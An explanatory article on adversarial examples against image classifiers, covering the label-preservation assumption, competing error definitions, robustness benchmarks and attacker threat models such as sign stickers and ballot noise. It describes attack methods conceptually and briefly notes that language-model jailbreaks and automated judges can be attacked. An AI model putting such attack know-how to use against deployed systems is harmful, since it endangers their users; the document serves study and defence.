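# Why Adversarial Examples Must Stay Close to a Labelled Image

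## What is an adversarial example?

An adversarial example is an input built to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) reproduces a well-known illustration in which an attacker very slightly changes the pixels in a photograph of a panda, and an image-recognition model then labels it a gibbon with high confidence. People still see a panda in the altered picture, so the model is wrong. Judging an answer wrong requires knowing the correct one, and an altered image does not come with a label. Researchers have mostly dealt with this by requiring the attacker to stay close to an image that already has one.

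### Images, classifiers and labels

A digital image is a list of numbers. A grey image has one number per pixel, which gives its brightness, and a colour image has three, for red, green and blue. Researchers usually rescale the numbers to run from 0 (dark) to 1 (full brightness). Ordinary image files use 256 levels of brightness, so the smallest step on that scale is 1/255, or about 0.004.

A classifier is a function from such a list to one label out of a fixed set. If $x$ is the image and $f$ the classifier, then $f(x)$ is the predicted label, for instance "7" or "ostrich". Developers fit $f$ to a large collection of labelled images and then measure its accuracy on a separate labelled collection, the test set. The true label of an image is the label that people would agree on if they saw it. The pixel list does not contain the true label, so a person has to look at the image and write it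 down. For images in a labelled dataset, someone has already done this.

Most of the research on adversarial images uses one of three datasets:

- **MNIST** holds grey images of single handwritten digits, 28 pixels by 28, so each image is a list of 784 numbers. It has 60,000 training images and ten labels, 0 to 9.
- **CIFAR-10** holds small colour photographs, 32 pixels by 32, in ten classes such as airplane, cat and frog. With three colour values per pixel, each image is a list of 3,072 numbers.
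- **ImageNet** holds larger photographs of everyday objects and animals. Its usual benchmark version has 1,000 classes, some of them as narrow as "goldfinch" or "hermit crab".

### The search for the smallest change

The current line of work began when Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, tested an assumption that most people in the field took for granted. A network that recognises objects well should tolerate tiny changes to its input, they reasoned, because a "small perturbation cannot change the object category of an image". To check this they took an image $x$, picked a wrong label $l$, and looked for the smallest list of pixel changes $r$ that would make the network answer $l$:

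$$\text{minimise } \|r\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l \quad \text{and} \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

Here $\|r\|$ is a single number measuring the overall size of the change, $m$ is the number of values in the image, and the last condition keeps every value between 0 and 1. The image $x$ is the source image, and the change $r$ is the perturbation.

Nobody can solve this problem exactly for a neural network of realistic size, so the researchers approximated it. They combined the size of the change and the network's loss for label $l$ into a single score. The loss falls as the network gets closer to outputting $l$. A standard optimisation routine adjusted all the pixels at once to lower the score, and the researchers varied the relative weight of the two quantities to find a small change that still produced the wrong label. This method requires access to the network's internals, because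 the routine has to calculate which direction to change each pixel.

Szegedy and colleagues' search succeeded on every image they tried, for networks trained on MNIST, ImageNet and images from YouTube. In the paper's best-known figure, the ImageNet network correctly classifies a set of randomly chosen photographs, then labels every one "ostrich" after they are altered. The average distortion over 64 such examples was about 0.0065, less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. Szegedy and colleagues described the altered images as hard to tell from the originals by eye. They didn't test this with human viewers, but it's hard to doubt for changes that small.

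Random noise causes far fewer errors than computed changes do. For one small MNIST network, computed changes with a typical size of 0.058 per pixel reduced accuracy on the training images to zero, while random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors. The pattern of the change therefore matters much more than its size. Changes computed for one network can also cause errors in a different network. After the researchers enlarged the changes computed for one MNIST network to a size of 0.1, a second network trained on entirely different images misclassified 43% of the altered images, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size.

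The researchers also added much stronger random noise, of size 1, and found the digits "hardly readable", yet the network's accuracy was still 51%. Accuracy here means agreement with the label of the original digit. It doesn't measure whether somebody who saw only the noisy version would give that label, or any label.

Attacks on classifiers are older than this paper, which introduced the term "adversarial examples". Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, trace them to theoretical work in 1988 and attacks on spam filters in 2004, and note that Biggio and colleagues independently found a similar method in 2013. The weakness persists in current models. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) describes an attack on models that take both images and text, and the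 attack needs access only to the part that processes the image.

### The broad definition and the narrow one

The literature uses "adversarial example" in two senses. OpenAI gave the broad definition, which covers any input that an attacker builds on purpose to make a model go wrong. It requires neither a small change nor a source image. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) adopt it in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* and give examples that don't involve subtle changes. Spammers compose advertising images from scratch to get past filters. Users of a phone app that detects whether a photograph shows a hot dog have fooled it with, among other things, a dachshund in a hot-dog costume.

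Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the OpenAI post, defended the broad definition in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) and added two refinements. First, he held that an adversarial example need not cause a mistake. If it had to, the error rate on adversarial examples would be 100% by definition, and nobody could measure an improvement. Second, he held that answers should be judged against correct behaviour, which human labels only approximate. If a person's answer were correct by definition, no image could fool a person, yet *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) set out to show that images can fool people who see them only briefly. For ordinary object recognition, human labels rarely differ from the correct answer when people have time to look, and in practice the answer they settle on is the best standard available.

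The narrow definition follows the experiment of 2013. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, describe adversarial examples as inputs that come from "applying small but intentionally worst-case perturbations to examples from the dataset". A more formal version starts from a source image $x$ with label $y$, which the model classifies correctly, and fixes a budget $\varepsilon$, the largest change that the attacker may make. An adversarial example is then any input $x^*$ with

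$$f(x^*) \neq f(x) \quad \text{and} \quad \|x^* - x\| \le \varepsilon$$

A source image's ε-ball is the set of all inputs within the budget of that image. Gilmer and colleagues surveyed more than fifty papers on defences and reported that nearly all followed rules of this kind, though many never stated a definition.

### Who says what the right answer is?

Both definitions involve a mistake, so both need a correct answer to compare with the model's. To define that answer formally, researchers imagine a labelling oracle, a judge that gives any input its true label. *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples* (2016) introduced an early version and noted that for images the oracle is often a group of human annotators.

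Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, give the oracle one more possible answer, written ⊥, for inputs that have no label. It needs this because most lists of 784 numbers look like static, and no digit is the right answer for static. With $\mathcal{O}$ for the oracle, the broad definition becomes short: an adversarial example is any input $x^*$ that an attacker has created such that

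$$f(x^*) \neq \mathcal{O}(x^*)$$

Taken literally, this definition would count every unreadable smudge as a successful attack, because the classifier must output a digit even when the oracle assigns none. Tramèr and colleagues avoid this by requiring the classifier to match the oracle only where the oracle assigns a class. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (2018) includes the restriction in its definition, which covers only images that have a label.

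The broad definition relies on an oracle that does not exist as software. A program that gave every image its true label would be a perfect classifier, which would make the model under test unnecessary. The only substitute is to show each new image to people, which is slow and expensive when an attack produces thousands of candidates. *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019) explains that once the attacker no longer has to start from a test image, the test set's labels cannot be used to show that the model is wrong.

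The narrow formula avoids the oracle. It contains only the model, the source image and a distance, all of which a computer can evaluate. The scoring program takes the label that a person gave the source image when the dataset was made and uses it as the correct answer for the altered image. This relies on the label-preservation assumption that every input in the ε-ball has the same true label as the source image.

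Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK*, call an adversarial example "grounded" if an attacker makes it from an ordinary labelled image. They list the finished input's label separately from the source image's label, which is sensible because an attacker with no limit on the changes could paint a cat over a panda. The distance limit is needed to justify giving the finished input the same label as its source.

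Suppose an attacker alters an image of an 8, and the model's answer changes from 8 to 3. If people still read the image as an 8, the model has made a mistake and the attack has worked. If the new strokes have turned the digit into a 3, the model is right, but a program that compares its answer with the old label will record an error. If people see only a blot, the oracle returns ⊥ and the image has no correct digit. The formula treats all three cases alike. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* presents narrow adversarial examples as a subset of broad ones, but its narrow definition still uses the oracle. In practice, researchers drop the oracle and rely on distance, and the narrow set then lies inside the broad one only where the label-preservation assumption holds.

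### Defences and how researchers score them

Researchers also use the copied label to defend models. In adversarial training, developers generate perturbed images while the model is learning and train it to give each one the label of its source image. Goodfellow and colleagues compared this to asking a person to label new points, but with the person replaced by "a heuristic labeler that copies labels from nearby points". On MNIST, adversarial training cut the error rate on their own fast attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Vassilev and colleagues still count it among the few kinds of defence that have held up, though it slows training and usually reduces accuracy somewhat on unaltered images.

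Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still gives their original label when an attacker may use any perturbation within the budget. An image counts as a failure if even one input in its ε-ball gets a different answer. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, reports that the most robust CIFAR-10 model on the public leaderboard RobustBench reaches 75.28% when no pixel value may move by more than 8/255. The same model scores 93.6% on unaltered images, where the best ordinary model gets 99.5%. (The leaderboard entries in that comparison end in 2024. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 76.63% for a model with built-in randomness, but under a different version of the attack, so the two figures don't compare directly.)

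Such figures are only as reliable as the attack used to measure them, because a stronger attack may find errors that a weaker one missed. Gilmer and colleagues write that by 2018, three papers had together shown that 18 published defences were less robust than their designers had reported.

Certified defences remove that doubt with a mathematical proof that, for a given image, no attack within a stated budget can change the model's answer, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. One common method, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to the image many times, takes the answer the model gives most often, and derives the guarantee from how often the model gives each answer. The proof covers only the model's answer. It relies on the label-preservation assumption that every image within the budget should still get that answer.

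## Why does closeness to a labelled example settle the correct label?

Robust accuracy, adversarial training and certified defences all rely on a label that nobody has given to the altered image itself. The justification is a short argument:

1. A person looked at the source image $x$ and gave it the label $y$.
2. The altered image $x^*$ lies within the budget $\varepsilon$ of $x$.
3. Every input within $\varepsilon$ of $x$ has the same true label as $x$.
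4. So the true label of $x^*$ is $y$.
5. The model's answer for $x^*$ is something other than $y$.
6. So the model is wrong about $x^*$.

A computer can look up or calculate steps 1, 2 and 5, and steps 4 and 6 follow from the others. Step 3, the label-preservation assumption, is the only step that researchers have to take on trust, provided the dataset's labels are right.

Step 3 is about images and the people who label them, so whether it holds doesn't depend on the model being tested. Szegedy and colleagues started from this premise, writing that imperceptibly tiny perturbations "do not normally change the underlying class". Their claim allows for exceptions and covers only changes too small to see.

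### Label propagation

Gilmer and colleagues describe the ε-ball as a "label propagation" mechanism, because the label a person gave an image is also applied to the unlabelled inputs around it. An ordinary test set measures a model only on the images it contains, but an attacker can submit any list of numbers. With label propagation, the model can be scored automatically on any input in the ball, without a person having to label it.

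The method works only for inputs near labelled ones, which make up very little of the space. Suppose each pixel of an MNIST digit may change by up to 0.3, the limit used to build the best-known MNIST defence. The ball of allowed images around that digit then covers at most 0.6 of each pixel's range, and so at most $0.6^{784}$ of all possible images, or about one part in $10^{174}$. The balls around all 60,000 training images together cover less than one part in $10^{169}$. Gilmer and colleagues note that images outside these balls are hard to evaluate automatically.

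Most of the rest is static, which has no correct label, so the loss is smaller than it appears from those numbers. But some of it is readable. Gilmer and colleagues attacked the same MNIST defence by changing only background pixels more than two pixels away from any dark ink. The digits stayed easy to read, but the model's accuracy fell to zero. Anyone could label these images by looking at them. However, they lie so far from their sources that a ball large enough to hold them would also contain images of other digits, so distance alone doesn't determine their labels.

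A label can also be copied only once, from a labelled image to an input near it. Suppose a researcher treated $x^*$ as a labelled image, drew a new ball around it, picked an input near the edge and repeated the process. A handwritten 3 could turn into an 8 in small steps and still carry the label 3. In *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019) state more generally that if the balls around the data points overlap to form one connected region, no model can match each point's label throughout its ball unless all the labels are the same.

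For the same reason, two source images with different labels must lie more than $2\varepsilon$ apart. Otherwise, the midpoint between them belongs to both balls and gets two labels. A computer can check this for a whole dataset, and one failing pair shows that the budget is too large. Passing the check doesn't prove that the budget is small enough, because the ball around a 3 may contain an image that people would call an 8 even if that image isn't in the dataset.

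The same reasoning helps determine how large the budget should be. Goodfellow, in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, recommends the largest $\varepsilon$ that still preserves the class, because a larger ball tests the model on more inputs. He calls it a common misconception that the aim is to keep perturbations imperceptible. If researchers could label every possible input, they would prefer to test on all of them. They set a budget because, without those labels, they can rely on the original label only near the labelled example.

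### Changes too small for an image file to record

For very small changes, Goodfellow and colleagues gave an argument for step 3 that doesn't depend on what people can see. An ordinary image file discards any detail finer than its 256 brightness levels. If every entry in a perturbation is smaller than one level, they reasoned, it makes no sense for a classifier to respond differently to $x^*$ and $x$. The two images differ by less than the precision of the measurement, so the difference carries no usable information about the object in the picture. They expect the same class whenever

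$$\|x^* - x\|_\infty < \varepsilon$$

where the norm $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single value, and $\varepsilon$ is small enough for the sensor or the file to discard. They restrict the argument to problems with "well-separated classes". Without that condition, a source image could sit so close to the border between two classes that even a negligible change would cross it.

The argument supports only tiny budgets. In the paper's ImageNet demonstration, where the model classified a panda as a gibbon, the attack changed each value by about the smallest step the file can record, which is already at the argument's limit. The CIFAR-10 leaderboard's budget of 8/255 is eight times that step. A file can record a change of that size, so the case for keeping the label has to come from how people see the altered images.

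Goodfellow and colleagues needed a different argument for MNIST, where they let each pixel change by up to 0.25, or about 64 brightness levels. They pointed out that MNIST pixels are essentially either ink or blank paper, and that people can read the altered digits without difficulty. If blank paper is 0 and ink is 1, a change of up to 0.25 leaves every blank pixel at 0.25 or below and every ink pixel at 0.75 or above, so rounding each pixel to the nearer of 0 and 1 restores the original image exactly.

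An image can lose its true label even when a program can recover the original. If an attacker could move each pixel by 0.49, rounding would still restore the digit. But the attacker could set blank pixels to 0.49 and ink pixels to 0.51, and people would struggle to see a digit in the almost uniform grey square. Since the true label is the answer that people would give, the information argument can't justify a large budget by itself, even on images as simple as these.

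### A toy problem that stayed unsolved

Gilmer and colleagues, including Goodfellow, write that the 2014 paper introduced this set-up as a toy problem with easy evaluation, not as a model of real attackers, in the hope that a solution would carry over to other problems. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow calls it the drosophila of adversarial machine learning, after the fruit fly that geneticists study because it is convenient. He had hoped that some simple method would do well both inside the ball, where researchers can measure performance, and on inputs that they can't score.

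By 2018, the best defences were trained directly on the quantity that the benchmark measures, and they failed to generalise outside the ball as researchers had hoped they would. For example, the MNIST model that resisted attacks limited by the largest change to any pixel broke when attackers limited the sum of the changes instead. A good score is therefore evidence about how a model handles inputs in the ball, but little evidence about how it handles the readable images beyond it.

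Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe the toy problem as largely unsolved after a decade of work, and regard robustness in the ball as necessary but not sufficient for a secure classifier. Their comparison with language models helps explain why image researchers needed the ball. Whether "dog" is a wrong answer depends on the picture, and if an attacker replaces a cat with a dog, "dog" is correct. Researchers therefore wanted to limit the attacker to changes that leave the cat in the picture.

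A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a language model produce harmful text despite its safeguards. Harmful text is a failure whatever the prompt was, so researchers don't have to preserve the meaning of a source input, and they almost always leave the prompt unrestricted. But without a labelled source input, they can't score the output automatically against a known label. They have to judge whether each output is harmful, and they usually give that task to another language model. Rando and colleagues report that these automated judges fall short of human judgement and may be open to attack themselves.

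### Three definitions of error

The six-step argument treats the true labels of $x$ and $x^*$ as the same, but formal definitions can distinguish them. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three definitions in the literature, which differ in what they compare with the model's prediction on $x^*$. As before, $f$ is the model and $\mathcal{O}$ is the labelling oracle.

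| Definition | The attack succeeds if | Names in the literature | Needed for scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed answer | $f(x^*) \neq f(x)$ | prediction change | the model |
| Source-label error | $f(x^*) \neq \mathcal{O}(x)$ | corrupted instance; constant-in-the-ball | the model and the source's label |
| True-label error | $f(x^*) \neq \mathcal{O}(x^*)$ | error region; exact-in-the-ball | the model and the true label of $x^*$ |

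Each definition gives an error rate: the probability that a randomly drawn source image has at least one input in its ε-ball for which the attack succeeds. With $B_\varepsilon(x)$ for the ball, the rate of source-label error is

$$\Pr_{x}\big[\,\exists\, x^* \in B_\varepsilon(x) : f(x^*) \neq \mathcal{O}(x)\,\big]$$

Robust accuracy is one minus this quantity, as far as the attack is strong enough to find the failures.

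The "in-the-ball" names come from Gourdeau and colleagues. A model has no constant-in-the-ball error if it gives the same answer, the source's label, everywhere in the ball. To have no exact-in-the-ball error, it must give the true label at every point in the ball, even where that label differs from the source's. The name "corrupted instance" comes from reading the constant-in-the-ball formula as a task of recovering an original image's label from a damaged copy. If somebody paints over a 3 until it is an 8, the required answer is still 3.

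Only true-label error matches the broad definition of an adversarial example, and Diochnos and colleagues recommend it as the default because it guarantees that the model is wrong about $x^*$. Measuring it directly would require knowing the true labels throughout the ball, so they separate the definition of an error from the method for estimating it. Source-label error can then serve as an estimate of true-label error, and its accuracy depends on how well the label-preservation assumption holds.

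The three definitions coincide under two assumptions, and the proof is short. Suppose the model is right about the source image, so that $f(x) = \mathcal{O}(x)$. Suppose also that the label-preservation assumption holds, so that $\mathcal{O}(x^*) = \mathcal{O}(x)$ for every $x^*$ in the ball. Then

$$f(x) = \mathcal{O}(x) = \mathcal{O}(x^*)$$

Each of the three definitions compares $f(x^*)$ with one of these terms. The terms are equal, so any $x^*$ that is a successful attack under one definition is successful under all three. If both assumptions hold for every source image that can occur, the three error rates are also equal.

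If the model is correct on $x$, a changed answer is equivalent to a source-label error. Without that assumption, the two can differ. For example, a model that answers "7" to every image never changes its answer, but it has a source-label error on every image of another digit, even before an attack. Label preservation makes source-label error equivalent to true-label error, however inaccurate the model is.

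Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, proposed a stricter definition based on a reference classifier, which for vision tasks is the human visual system. They count a perturbation as adversarial only if the model agrees with the reference on $x$, the reference gives $x$ and $x^*$ the same label, and the model gives $x^*$ a different one. A perturbation that changes the true label therefore never counts against the model. An image the model gets wrong before any attack doesn't count either, because they treat it as an ordinary error.

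*Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) describes this definition, source-label error and true-label error as equivalent for natural data such as images or voice, because small perturbations there do not change the true label. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, also write that the definitions coincide in natural settings such as image classification, but they warn that a definition based on the source's label does not always guarantee a real misclassification. The equivalence can be proved only by assuming that perturbations preserve the true label. For images, that assumption is an empirical claim about a particular perturbation budget, and "small" does not specify which budgets satisfy it.

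### A perfect classifier with a 10% error rate

A one-dimensional example shows what happens when the assumption fails. The inputs are numbers drawn uniformly from −1 to 1, the true label is the input's sign, and the budget is 0.1. The model outputs the sign of its input, so it is always correct.

An attacker can move a source point from 0.04 to −0.03, a distance of 0.07. The model's answer changes from positive to negative, and negative is correct. But the source's label was positive, so a program that scores source-label error records a mistake. The attacker can change the answer in this way for every source point between −0.1 and 0.1. That interval has length 0.2 out of a total of 2, so the perfect classifier has a source-label error rate of 10%. Its rate of changed answers is also 10%, because it classifies every source point correctly. Its error rate is zero under both the true-label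 definition and the definition of Suggala and colleagues.

No other model can fail on less than that 10%. We can pair each point $x$ between 0 and 0.2 with the negative point $x - 0.2$. Their midpoint lies within 0.1 of both, and the model can give it only one answer, so at least one point of each pair counts as a failure. The failures cover a length of at least 0.2, which is 10% of the whole range.

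Models that make real mistakes can tie with the perfect one, however. Compare the perfect classifier with a model that answers "positive" only above 0.05, and with another that answers "positive" every time:

| Model | Error without an attack | Source-label error | True-label error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct sign | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Positive only above 0.05 | 2.5% | 10% | 12.5% |
| Always positive | 50% | 50% | 55% |

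The first two models do equally well on source-label error. Putting the border in the right place doesn't improve a model's score, because the score doesn't separate genuine failures from the unavoidable ones near the border.

A larger budget makes the ranking worse. At a budget of 0.6, the attacker can push every point between −0.6 and 0.6 across zero, so the perfect classifier has a source-label error rate of 60%. The model that always answers "positive" stays at 50% and now ranks above it. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (Gourdeau, 2023) gives an example in which this happens at the smallest possible budget. The inputs are strings of 0s and 1s, and the label depends on whether the number of 1s in certain positions is odd or even. Flipping the value at any one of those positions changes the true label, so with a budget of one flip the perfect classifier has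 a source-label error rate of 100%. A model that always gives the same answer has a rate of 50% when all strings are equally likely.

In both examples, source-label error makes a good model look bad, but it can also make a model look much safer than it is. Diochnos and colleagues studied rules of the form "answer yes if every bit on a given list is 1", applied to random strings of bits, and measured the attacker's budget in flipped bits. Suppose the true rule has 4 bits on its list, and a model has learned a list of 100. In a typical random string, about 50 of those 100 bits are 0, and an attacker must flip them all to make the model answer yes. By the paper's formula, changing the model's answer takes 50 flips on average, so the model looks very stable.

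Causing a genuine mistake takes far fewer flips. The attacker can set the 4 bits on the true list to 1, so that the correct answer becomes yes while the model still answers no. By the paper's bound, a true-label error in this case takes at most 5 flips on average. A scoring program that has only the source's label would mark the model's unchanged answer as correct. In the paper, robustness measured against the source's label grows with the length of the learned list, as does robustness measured by changed answers, so either measure would make this model look at least ten times as hard to attack as it is.

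### How far the data must lie from the border

Both distortions disappear if the true label never changes within the budget of any source point. In the sign example, if inputs are drawn only from below −0.1 or above 0.1, no permitted change can cross zero, so the perfect classifier has zero error under every definition. Suggala and colleagues express this label-preservation assumption in terms of probability and call it a margin condition. It requires that, with probability 1, a randomly drawn $x$ has no input within $\varepsilon$ that the reference classifier labels differently.

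They used it to examine the then-common claim that robustness and ordinary accuracy inevitably conflict. Their theorem concerns a classifier chosen to minimise ordinary error plus a weighted penalty for the additional source-label errors that an attacker can cause. If the margin condition holds, the classifier that minimises this sum also has the lowest possible ordinary error, so the two aims don't conflict. If the condition fails and the penalty has enough weight, the classifier that minimises the sum does not have the lowest ordinary error. Under their own definition, which ignores perturbations that change the true label, they found no conflict with or without the margin.

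A small experiment illustrates the result. It used 100,000 points drawn from two squares on a plane, with every point at least 1 unit from the line midway between the squares. In one square 70% of the labels were positive, and in the other 70% were negative, so no classifier could have an error rate below 30%. Linear classifiers trained with budgets up to 1 had an error rate of 30%. With budgets above 1, the error rate could rise when the penalty had a large weight.

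The theorem describes the best function that could exist, chosen with full knowledge of the data, so it doesn't imply that ordinary training finds a robust model. In another construction, a classifier comes within 2 percentage points of the best possible accuracy, and an attacker can still cause genuine errors on at least 95% of inputs.

Whether real datasets have enough margin depends on the classes and the budget. Gourdeau contrasts CIFAR-10, where classes such as boat and dog look well separated, with MNIST, where a few strokes would turn a 3 into an 8 and some digits could already pass for either a 1 or a 7. This judgement comes from looking at the pictures and doesn't give a safe value of $\varepsilon$ for either dataset. Suggala and colleagues cite a user study suggesting that CIFAR-10 lacks enough margin at a budget of 0.1 per value, about three times the usual 8/255. They wrote that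 the question was still open for the budgets researchers normally use.

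## Must the change be invisible, or only leave the content intact?

The label-preservation assumption allows visible changes, as long as people would still give the picture the same label. Many researchers also require that a human observer wouldn't notice the change, because they have in mind an attacker who must get past people as well as the model. Both requirements lead to a limit on the size of the perturbation, so they are easy to confuse.

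The implication between them runs in one direction only. If people can't tell $x^*$ from $x$, they have no basis for labelling the two differently, so an invisible change keeps the label:

$$x^* \text{ indistinguishable from } x \;\Rightarrow\; \mathcal{O}(x^*) = \mathcal{O}(x)$$

A change can be visible and still leave the content intact. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white rectangular stickers on a real stop sign. Any driver can see the stickers and still recognise the stop sign. But a classifier the researchers had trained mistook it for a 45 mph speed limit sign in every image from their stationary tests and in 84.8% of the video frames they shot from a moving car.

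An invisible change to a road sign would have been little use, because a camera might not pick it up from a distance. The researchers instead made their stickers look like graffiti, which people see on road signs and ignore, and called the result "visible, but inconspicuous". The label-preservation assumption would break only if people misread the sign, and a passer-by might notice the stickers, or even suspect an attack, and still read it correctly.

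Researchers still merge the two requirements. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026), a medical-imaging paper, justifies imperceptibility as a way to keep the scan's content unchanged. The inference is valid, but imperceptibility is a much stronger condition than that purpose requires.

### The argument for stealth

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, give the security reason for wanting invisible changes. They argue that adversarial examples are dangerous because people don't recognise them as attacks. Once somebody spots an attack, ordinary measures can often prevent the harm. For example, an airport guard who notices that a traveller is wearing a disguise can detain them, and it no longer matters much that the face-recognition system failed.

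On this view, a norm is a proxy for how alike two images look. Sharif and colleagues point out that defenders also use it to decide that two images belong to the same class, so one threshold has to serve both purposes. They then tested with human participants whether it serves either. They also set aside attacks that use images that look meaningless or harmless to people but that a model classifies as street signs. The stealth argument, in this form, doesn't apply to these attacks because the image doesn't need to resemble any particular source.

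The argument depends on a person who looks at the input in time and can act on what they see. Many systems have no such person. Even where there is one, they rarely have the source image to compare with, so they usually have to judge whether the input looks wrong by itself. An attacker can make a large change without making the input look wrong, as the graffiti stickers were meant to do.

### Five kinds of attacker

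Gilmer and colleagues tried to work out which restrictions real attackers face. They sorted attackers by the inputs they are free to submit and looked for a plausible scenario for each kind.

| Attacker | Starting point | What the input must satisfy | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | an input the attacker didn't choose | people can't tell it from the original | none found |
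| Content-preserving perturbation | an input the attacker didn't choose | it keeps the original's content | pirated pay-per-view video |
| Non-suspicious input | anything | it looks or sounds genuine to people | voice assistant |
| Content-constrained input | anything | it carries a certain payload | spam, malware |
| Unconstrained input | anything | nothing | stolen phone |

A pirate who streams a boxing match to people who haven't paid has to get it past software that searches for copies. The viewers want the pirate to succeed, so they'll put up with cropping, an added border or a recording of somebody's television, provided they can follow the fight. Pirates already make these changes, which are large and obvious.

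In the voice-assistant case, an attacker hides a command in a voicemail or television advertisement so that a device in the home unlocks a door or buys something. Gilmer and colleagues were less sure of this case because it requires someone in the room whose suspicions matter and a device that doesn't read the command back aloud. An attacker who doesn't mind the device confirming the command aloud probably wouldn't mind a strange-sounding recording either.

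Spammers need their advertisement to arrive. Malware authors only need their program to keep working, so human perception may not matter at all. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone through its face recognition can hold anything in front of the camera, because nobody else is watching.

Only the attackers in the first two rows start from an input whose label a scoring program could copy. In the other three rows, the correct label has to come from another source, often the attacker's purpose. For example, an advertisement for pills is spam regardless of what it was made from.

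Gilmer and colleagues could not find a compelling case for the first row. They accepted that a less noticeable attack can be more useful, because the attacker can deny it more easily or use it for longer before anyone notices. But this is only a preference, since an attacker who can't make an invisible change can make a visible one or choose a different starting point.

They also examined the scenarios other researchers had used to motivate small perturbations. An attacker who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can cover it with a bag or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works from every angle. Cars have to cope with missing signs anyway. Someone trying to get past a face-recognition checkpoint with guards would do better with a good prosthetic mask than with patterned glasses, since the mask might fool the guards too.

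Later work on commercial systems gives another reason to doubt the sign scenario. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) reports that many commercial sign-recognition systems keep a detected sign in memory until the car passes it. To hide a sign from such a system, an attack has to work at every moment when a detection could put the sign in memory. An attack that works on 84.8% of frames fails on about one in seven.

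### Ballots and licence plates

*Busting the Paper Ballot* (Mahmood, Verma and colleagues, 2025) later provided the best candidate for the empty row. It considers an attacker who has broken into a company that prints ballots. The attacker adds faint noise to the blank bubble beside one candidate's name, so that a machine-learning vote counter reads it as filled in. The bubble has to look empty because the voter will see it when marking the ballot by hand.

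Such an attack could change the outcome of a close race even if it rarely worked. Suppose the leader has 45% of the ballots, the trailing candidate has 43%, the other 12% are blank in that contest, and the noise works on one ballot in ten. The noise turns a tenth of the blank ballots into votes for the trailing candidate, who rises to 44.2%, and adds a second mark to a tenth of the leader's ballots. If 30% of the voters with those double-marked ballots submit them anyway and the machine discards their votes, the leader falls to 43.65% and loses. The margin, the blank rate and both success rates follow an example in the paper.

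The threat is hypothetical, because Mahmood and colleagues attacked models they had trained themselves, not any manufacturer's. At noise levels they judged imperceptible in print, the attack worked on about 99% of blank bubbles for the weakest model and on none for the most resilient models.

Whether the attacker needs strict indistinguishability is also debatable. A follow-up paper, *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (Kamal, Eada and colleagues, 2026), requires only that a voter who inspects the ballot wouldn't think someone had filled it in or tampered with it. Voters don't have a clean ballot to compare it with, so a slight greyness might pass for cheap printing. That puts the case somewhere between the first and third rows of the table. Still, the attacker has far less room for visible changes than a pirate or a spammer does, and Gilmer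 and colleagues' claim looks weaker than it did in 2018.

Licence plates are a less clear case. Gilmer and colleagues had dismissed adversarial plates as a way to defeat traffic cameras, because a misread plate would only send the photograph to a human reviewer. They argued that a driver would do better with simulated mud or a spray that overexposes the photograph. Carscoops, a car-news site, has since reported on a decal of small dots, made by the musician and engineer Benn Jordan, which is meant to confuse plate-reading cameras while leaving the plate readable to people. It adds that most people probably couldn't spot the decal without help, and that using one could now lead to jail in Florida. Drivers therefore have a reason to keep the dots inconspicuous, but the attack would work just as well if everyone could see them.

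### An attack with no perturbation at all

An attacker who only wants to cause an error without arousing suspicion may not need to change the image at all. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits ordinary, unaltered images until the model gets one wrong. An observer has no change to notice, and the label isn't in doubt.

If a model is wrong on a share $e$ of ordinary images, an attacker needs $1/e$ attempts on average to find an error. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison is right on 93.6% of unaltered images, so finding an error takes about 16 attempts. The best ordinary model is right on 99.5%, so it takes about 200. By this measure, the robust model is much easier to attack. Gilmer and colleagues found that many of the defences they reviewed also increased the error rate on the test set.

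In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow adds that the attacker needs only one success. Once the attacker finds an image that the model gets wrong, they can keep submitting it. An error rate of 0.5% is therefore less reassuring than it appears, unless something prevents repeated attempts, as when a social media company bans users after their first prohibited upload.

Gilmer and colleagues made the opposite point by attacking MNIST digits with plainly visible changes to the background. Their attack cut the best-known defence's accuracy to zero. They had in mind an attacker who wants to post a compromising picture of a particular person and must get it past an automatic filter. The picture must clearly show that person but can otherwise look as odd as the attacker likes. As a substitute for this requirement, they asked that the original digit stay clearly readable.

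A much cruder attack also did well. Gilmer and colleagues drew a straight line across the digit at a random angle, with no information about the model's weights, design or training data. If the model still classified the digit correctly, they tried again. The median number of attempts before an error was six.

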